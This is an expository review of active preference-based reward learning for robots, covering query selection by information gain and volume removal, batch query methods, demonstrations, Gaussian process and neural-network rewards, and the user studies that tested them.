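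For the stopping rule, Bıyık and colleagues assigned a lower cost to queries when the trajectories differed mainly in one feature, assuming that people find such queries easier to interpret. They used 100 simulated users to set the base cost so that the robot would stop once its alignment score had levelled off, then tested the rule on 100 others. The robot stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. This supports the rule in ordinary cases, but the researchers chose the cost to make the robot stop at a sensible time, not by asking people how much their time was worth.

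Fifteen people took part in user studies of the driving and tossing simulations, and 12 in a study with a real Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, a step meant to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each one.

After each question, participants rated how easy it was to choose, on a seven-point scale. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). They also reported more pairs they couldn't tell apart with volume removal. This difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005), but not for the Fetch robot.

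At the end of the two simulations, participants compared a trajectory based on each learned reward and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05 in both). The researchers left out this comparison for the Fetch robot because computing the best trajectories would have taken too long. The evidence that easier questions lead to better behaviour therefore comes only from simulated robots. The study also didn't test randomly chosen questions, so it doesn't measure how much active selection itself helps real people.

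### Starting from demonstrations

DemPref, the 2019 method of Palan and colleagues that combines demonstrations with comparisons, treats a demonstration ξ as evidence for weights that give it a high reward. The likelihood is proportional to exp(β w·Φ(ξ)), where β reflects how reliable demonstrations are. DemPref starts from the resulting belief instead of a uniform one, then chooses queries by volume removal. In simulation, one demonstration followed by ten queries did as well as 20 to 35 queries without a demonstration. Three demonstrations were worse than one on the Fetch task, where good demonstrations were hard to produce.

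In the 15-person study described earlier, each participant trained a real Fetch arm with one demonstration and 15 queries, and also with five demonstrations alone. Participants preferred the system that combined demonstrations and queries for use on a similar task (p = 0.0201). Robots trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the goal because they had learned to avoid the obstacle too strongly. Several participants complained that the combined system was slow, since it took about 45 seconds to generate each query.

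In the journal version, Bıyık and colleagues replace volume removal with information gain and argue that demonstrations should come first, because the robot can adapt its questions to a demonstration but can't choose what the person demonstrates. Their proof assumes that a greedy series of questions gains at least as much information as any other series, which is true of a single question but not generally of several. In their simulations, putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better.

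Later research suggests that questions chosen by information gain can mislead people. Someone who keeps getting questions about one feature may conclude that the robot hasn't understood things it has already learned.

### Telling people what the question is about

*Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) addresses this problem by explaining each question. Merker and colleagues observe that people demonstrating a task can't pay attention to everything. Someone carrying a mug may keep it upright but forget to stay clear of a laptop. The robot can then form a confident but wrong belief about the laptop and waste its first queries correcting it.

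Their method classifies features as well taught, poorly taught or irrelevant. It uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect poorly taught features and a language model to identify irrelevant ones. It keeps the belief about the well-taught features, discards what the demonstrations implied about the poorly taught ones, and pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so maximizing information gain leads to questions about them without any change to the score. The robot's explanations direct people to the same features.

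The researchers simulated a robot arm carrying either a utensil near a stove or a coffee cup near a laptop. They measured the true reward of the robot's 20 highest-ranked trajectories, relative to the range of possible rewards. Across 20 combinations of poorly taught features, the corrected belief beat standard information gain by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four queries in one of the stove settings.

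In simulation, when the demonstrations left only one feature poorly covered, performance peaked after a few queries with explanations and then fell. The answers gave more and more information about that feature but none about how to balance it against the others. As that feature's weight grew, the limit ‖w‖ ≤ 1 forced the other weights to shrink.

Twelve people then tested the standard and corrected beliefs, each with and without explanations. In each of the four conditions, they answered ten queries about a robot that had learned too little about the laptop and ten about one that had learned too little about keeping away from a person.

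| Hypothesis | p | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected belief improves the learned reward | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Explanations improve the learned reward | < 0.001 | Yes |
| Explanations make questions easier to answer | 0.002 | Yes |
| Explanations make the purpose of questions clearer | 0.026 | Yes |
| Explanations help people express what the robot needs to learn | 0.113 | No |
| People prefer to have explanations | 0.231 | No |

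The two changes also reinforced each other (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Explanations lowered the average workload score from about 25 to 17 out of 100, whereas the corrected belief had no effect on workload and no significant overall effect on ease. The robot therefore learned more from better-targeted questions, but they weren't noticeably easier for people. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritize the named feature over the others, a problem of balance that also appeared in the simulations.

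Conditions in the study favored the method. The robot started with a belief based on simulated demonstrations and received the correct list of poorly taught features, so it didn't have to detect them. Participants taught the robot four assigned objectives, such as keeping the mug upright, rather than their own preferences. With real demonstrations, the robot might mistake a well-taught feature for a poorly taught one. In the simulations, such mistakes discarded useful information and left the robot worse off until new answers replaced it.

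## Batches of queries and nonlinear rewards

When a robot generates questions one at a time, the person has to wait while the robot samples from its belief and searches for the next pair of trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh found in 2018 that volume removal took an average of 79.2 seconds per query in a driving simulation and 177.4 seconds for landing a spacecraft. At that rate, 60 questions about driving would mean 79 minutes of waiting.

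They had the robot prepare ten queries at once instead. The robot updates its belief and prepares the next batch only after the person has answered all ten. Several people with similar preferences could also share a batch and answer in parallel. But the robot has to choose the tenth query without knowing the answers to the first nine.

### Why the ten best queries are nearly the same query

Scoring every query in a large pool and taking the top ten is likely to produce ten nearly identical queries. A query's score changes smoothly with ψ, the difference between the two trajectories' features, so the queries closest to the best one score almost as well as it does.

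The example with four weight vectors shows the drawback. Suppose the robot can ask two queries from a pool of four: queries 1 and 2 from before, and two new ones that resemble query 1.

| Query | ψ (speed, distance) | Information gain on its own (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.1, 0) | 0.53 |
| 4 | (3.0, 0.2) | 0.53 |
| 5 | (2.5, 1.0) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (0, 3.1) | 0.41 |

Queries 1 and 4 have the highest scores, but together they yield only 0.74 bits, because the answer to query 4 mostly repeats the answer to query 1. Queries 1 and 2 together yield 0.85 bits, although query 2 has the lowest score in the pool.

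Scoring every possible batch would solve the problem, but there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten queries from 200, so Bıyık and Sadigh looked for shortcuts.

### Four ways to pick a batch

The robot samples 500,000 pairs of trajectories in advance and computes ψ for each. Before every batch, it scores all the pairs by volume removal. Greedy selection takes the ten best. The other three methods take the 200 best and look among them for ten that differ from one another.

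Medoid selection groups the 200 queries into ten clusters by the distance between their ψ vectors and takes the most central query, the medoid, from each. The cluster's average wouldn't work because there may be no pair of drivable trajectories that produces it. With two clusters in the example, queries 1, 4 and 5 would form one and query 2 the other, so the robot would ask queries 4 and 2.

Boundary medoid selection first keeps only the queries whose ψ vectors lie on the boundary of the convex hull of all the ψ vectors. It then clusters the remaining queries, which tends to spread the chosen ones further apart.

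Successive elimination also uses the scores when it thins out the shortlist:

1. Find the two remaining queries whose ψ vectors are closest together.
2. Remove the one with the lower score.
3. Repeat until ten queries remain, which takes 190 removals.

To choose two queries in the example, the robot first compares queries 1 and 4, which are 0.22 apart, and removes query 4. Queries 1 and 5 are now the closest pair, 1.2 apart, so the robot removes query 5 as well. This leaves queries 1 and 2, the better batch.

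Bıyık and Sadigh compared the methods on a simple linear system with a simulated person who sometimes made mistakes. Choosing queries one at a time required the fewest queries. Among the batch methods, successive elimination did best on average, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection. Successive elimination was significantly better than greedy and medoid selection (p < 0.05), but its lead over boundary medoids was less certain.

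### How much time batches save

With successive elimination, the average time per query fell to about 5.5 seconds for driving and 4.1 seconds for the spacecraft. Greedy selection took almost exactly as long, so making the batch diverse adds almost no time.

The comparison favours the batch methods, as Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge, because batches came from trajectories sampled in advance, whereas the one-at-a-time method optimized over continuous actions. But they argue that even with a list of presampled trajectories, the one-at-a-time method would have to sample from its belief and search the list again for every question.

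Their figures give a rough estimate of how much the list contributed. At 5.5 seconds per query, a batch of ten driving queries takes 55 seconds. If the robot did the same work for every question instead of once per batch, the list alone would cut the wait per question from 79 to about 55 seconds for driving and from 177 to about 41 for the spacecraft. Batching then cuts the wait tenfold.

Bıyık and Sadigh prove that greedy selection and successive elimination remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if they ask b·ln(1/ε) times as many queries, where b is the batch size. Both methods always keep the query with the highest score, so every batch contains the query that the 2017 method would have asked. The proof assumes that the rest of the batch removes nothing. With batches of ten, a 95% guarantee therefore requires about 30 times as many queries as the best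 strategy, compared with three times for single queries. The theorem doesn't cover the medoid methods, which can drop the highest-scoring query, as medoid selection does in the example.

### What ten people taught the robot

Ten people aged 18 to 53 each answered 150 queries about driving and 150 about tossing an object into one of two baskets. The robot chose the queries by successive elimination. The researchers judged that about 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable tossing. Both figures are far above the 10 or 15 questions per person in the other user studies.

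The driving weights were similar, although two people differed somewhat about collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near misses. Tossing preferences varied more. Three people preferred the nearer basket. Most of the others aimed for the farther one, but they disagreed about whether the nearer basket was an acceptable second best or worse than a long throw that missed.

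The method can therefore detect differences between people when the task allows them. The instructions probably contributed to the contrast, because the researchers told participants to aim for safe and efficient driving but let them choose either basket. The study had no comparison method, so it can't show how many questions active selection saved.

### Diversity from a determinant

Successive elimination uses the scores only to decide which of two neighbours to remove. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) uses a determinantal point process, a distribution over sets that gives diverse sets higher probability, to weigh score and diversity together. The paper also replaces volume removal with information gain.

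The process starts from a matrix with one row and one column per query. The entry for queries i and j is qᵢ·sᵢⱼ·qⱼ, where q is a query's information gain and s is the similarity of the pair:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

The similarity is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the part of the matrix that belongs to its queries. For a batch of two, this is

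qᵢ² qⱼ² (1 − sᵢⱼ²).

A batch with two identical queries has a probability of zero, however high their scores. In the example, with σ = 1, the batch of queries 1 and 2 is about twelve times as probable as the batch of queries 1 and 4.

Finding the most probable batch exactly is NP-hard, so the algorithm approximates it by adding one query at a time, always the one that makes the determinant largest.

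In simulations with 100 reward functions per task, this method learned significantly faster than every other batch method on four of five tasks (p < 0.005). Successive elimination did best on the fifth task, which was landing the spacecraft. The comparison included a direct search for the best batch by simulated annealing, a form of randomized trial and error, with the same time limit as the slowest of the other methods. The batch methods took roughly 3 to 4 seconds per query, but the earlier reservation about timing also applies to this comparison, because the one-at-a-time baseline still had to optimize over continuous actions. The determinant method has not been tested with people, since the user study in the 2024 article is the earlier one with successive elimination.

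*APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh) describes a Python library that implements all these batch methods, along with volume removal, information gain and several other ways of scoring queries. Researchers can substitute their own choice models or query types.

### Why a linear reward misses the middle target

The reward model must be able to represent what the person wants, however quickly the robot can generate questions. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, illustrate this with a version of mini-golf. A Fetch robot hits a ball towards eight targets, and only the person knows how many points each one is worth. The only two features are the angle and speed of the shot, which the robot controls.

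A reward that is linear in the shot's angle and speed is highest at an extreme of the robot's range. If the person's favourite target is in the middle, no choice of weights will make the robot aim for it. An engineer could add the distance to each target as a feature, but in this task the robot doesn't know where the targets are.

### A belief over functions

Bıyık and colleagues let the reward be any function f of the features and represent the robot's belief about f as a Gaussian process. For any finite set of trajectories, the process gives their rewards a joint normal distribution. A kernel sets the covariance between two rewards according to how similar the trajectories' features are. A common kernel for feature vectors x and x′ is exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²), which is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Learning that a trajectory is good therefore raises the expected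 reward of trajectories with similar features and hardly affects those with very different features.

Adding 10 to every reward would leave all the person's preferences unchanged, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of f. The researchers remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward at zero for one arbitrary feature vector x₀. The kernel becomes

k(x, x′) = exp(−θ‖x − x′‖²) − exp(−θ‖x − x₀‖² − θ‖x′ − x₀‖²).

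At x = x′ = x₀, both terms equal 1 and the variance is zero, so there is no uncertainty about the reward there. Far from x₀, the second term vanishes and the ordinary kernel remains.

For the person's answers, they use the probit model instead of the logistic curve:

P(first | f) = F((f(x_A) − f(x_B)) / (√2·σ)).

F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and σ measures how noisy the answers are. The curve has nearly the same S-shape as the logistic one.

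Multiplying a normal distribution by probit curves gives a belief that is no longer normal, so the robot uses the Laplace approximation. It takes the rewards at which the true belief peaks as the mean of a new normal distribution, and chooses the covariance to match how sharply the logarithm of the belief curves at that peak. A sharp peak gives a small variance. The result is again a Gaussian process, which the robot can update with the next answer. Expectation propagation, an alternative, is more accurate but slower.

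The robot still scores queries by information gain. Sampling whole functions would be much more expensive than sampling weights, so Bıyık and colleagues derive an approximate formula. Let Δ be the difference between the two expected rewards, g the variance of the robot's belief about that difference, and c = π·ln(2)·σ². The score is

h(F(Δ / √(2σ² + g))) − √(c / (c + 2g)) · exp(−Δ² / (c + 2g)),

where h is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, as before.

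If both trajectories have the same expected reward, Δ = 0 and the score simplifies to 1 − √(c / (c + 2g)). With σ = 1, two very different trajectories that the robot has no information about have g = 2 and score 0.41 bits. A trivial query has g = 0, so it still scores zero.

### The mini-golf study

Ten people aged 19 to 28 gave the eight targets scores from 2 to 9. Each then answered 50 questions in shuffled order, 15 from each of three methods and five random ones for testing. At the end, the robot played the best shot according to each learned reward, and participants rated the shots from 1 to 9.

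| Method | Test answers predicted correctly | Average rating of final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, active queries | 0.74 | 6.9 |
| Linear reward, active queries | 0.62 | 3.4 |
| Gaussian process, random queries | 0.62 | 5.1 |

The active Gaussian process did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures (p < 0.05). Accuracy was measured on only five test questions per person, or 50 in total, so the gap between 0.74 and 0.62 is six answers. The ratings are stronger evidence because they measure what the robot did with the reward. The linear method's low rating is unsurprising because it could succeed only with people whose favourite target was near the edge.

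In simulations of driving and tossing, the Gaussian process also predicted preferences better than a linear model when the true reward was quadratic. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process caught up. Active queries beat random ones on a test set spread evenly over the feature space. The researchers note that with too many test trajectories, random querying could look just as good or better. Most trajectories produced by random actions are uninteresting, and the robot mainly learns about those from random queries.

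### Looking only for the best trajectory

Learning the whole reward function can be wasteful. Someone adjusting an exoskeleton's gait wants the most comfortable gait and doesn't need the robot to rank the bad ones. For such cases, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, always use the trajectory with the highest expected reward so far as one of the two options, so the robot searches only for the other.

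With 1,000 trajectories to choose from, the faster version searches 1,000 candidates instead of about 500,000 pairs. A query took 0.12 seconds, compared with about 83 seconds for the original version. The original had therefore brought back the long wait that batches were meant to remove. In the simulated driving and swimming tasks, the faster version also found good trajectories with fewer questions, but in driving the original eventually found better ones. The faster version can miss the best trajectory if it lies in a region where the robot wrongly predicts low reward.

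The journal article also tests the method without designed features, using ten raw quantities from a simulated swimming robot, such as joint angles and motor torques, averaged over time. When the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process still trailed the linear model after 200 queries. In ten dimensions, few trajectories are close enough for one answer to help predict the next. More features also require more computation, and more answers give the robot a larger matrix to invert. Engineers therefore still had to design the features and keep their number small.

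### Learning the features

In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Sydney Katz and colleagues kept the linear reward but added a feature that the robot learned from the person's answers. A small neural network computes this feature from the car's position across the road, heading, speed and distance from the other car. The software trains the network and the linear reward's weights together to predict which trajectory the person chose.

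Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 actively chosen questions, then a shared set of 75 test questions. The learned feature improved prediction for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose answers the hand-coded features already predicted best.

The best trajectories were almost identical for all but one participant with hand-coded features alone, but varied between participants with the learned feature. This supports Sadigh and colleagues' suspicion that their features had been too limited to show individual differences. But nobody asked the participants whether they preferred their own trajectory to someone else's, and a network trained on 70 answers could produce some variation by chance.

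The choice of inputs still mattered. One person's learned feature couldn't distinguish being ahead of the other car from being behind it, because the network received only the distance between the cars. After the researchers added an input for whether the cars were moving apart, the feature showed that this person preferred to be in front.

The robot had chosen all its questions using the hand-coded features, and the software trained the network only afterwards. The questions therefore didn't target what the network still had to learn.

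### Active queries for neural networks

To choose questions for a neural-network reward, the robot needs a belief over the network's parameters. With 5,000 parameters, a normal distribution requires a covariance matrix of 25 million entries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) reduces the problem to 200 dimensions.

They first train the network on eight answered comparisons and record how its parameters change. From this record, they compute 200 directions that capture most of the change. The robot then keeps a normal distribution over positions along these directions and does not vary the parameters in any other direction.

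An extended Kalman filter updates this belief after each answer. Engineers often use this method to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Here the network's parameters take the place of the object's position, and the person's answer that of the measurement. The filter approximates the choice model by a straight line near the current estimate, which keeps the belief a normal distribution. Each update needs only the latest answer, whereas the competing methods retrained on all the answers. The robot draws 100 networks from the belief to score queries by information gain.

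Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated tasks involving walking robots, a hand twirling a pen, and mazes. Simulated people answered 60 questions per task. The method ran about five times faster than training an ensemble of five networks. With active queries, it also predicted preferences significantly better than three of the four alternatives and about as well as the fourth.

Choosing the questions actively made little difference, however. Over the course of learning, active queries beat random ones by 0.01 on a normalized measure of predictive accuracy (p = 0.077), and Zhou and Biyik conclude that the two performed on par. For the ensemble, active queries had an advantage of 0.12 (p < 0.001). The new method makes active querying computationally practical for neural networks, but on these tasks it didn't significantly reduce the number of questions needed.

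Zhou and Bıyık also used answers that other researchers had collected from crowd workers. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with active queries than with random ones. Zhou and Bıyık think this is probably because the answers came from many people with different preferences, which a belief with a single peak can't represent. Human error may also have contributed, since the simulated people made mistakes exactly as the choice model assumes and real people may not.
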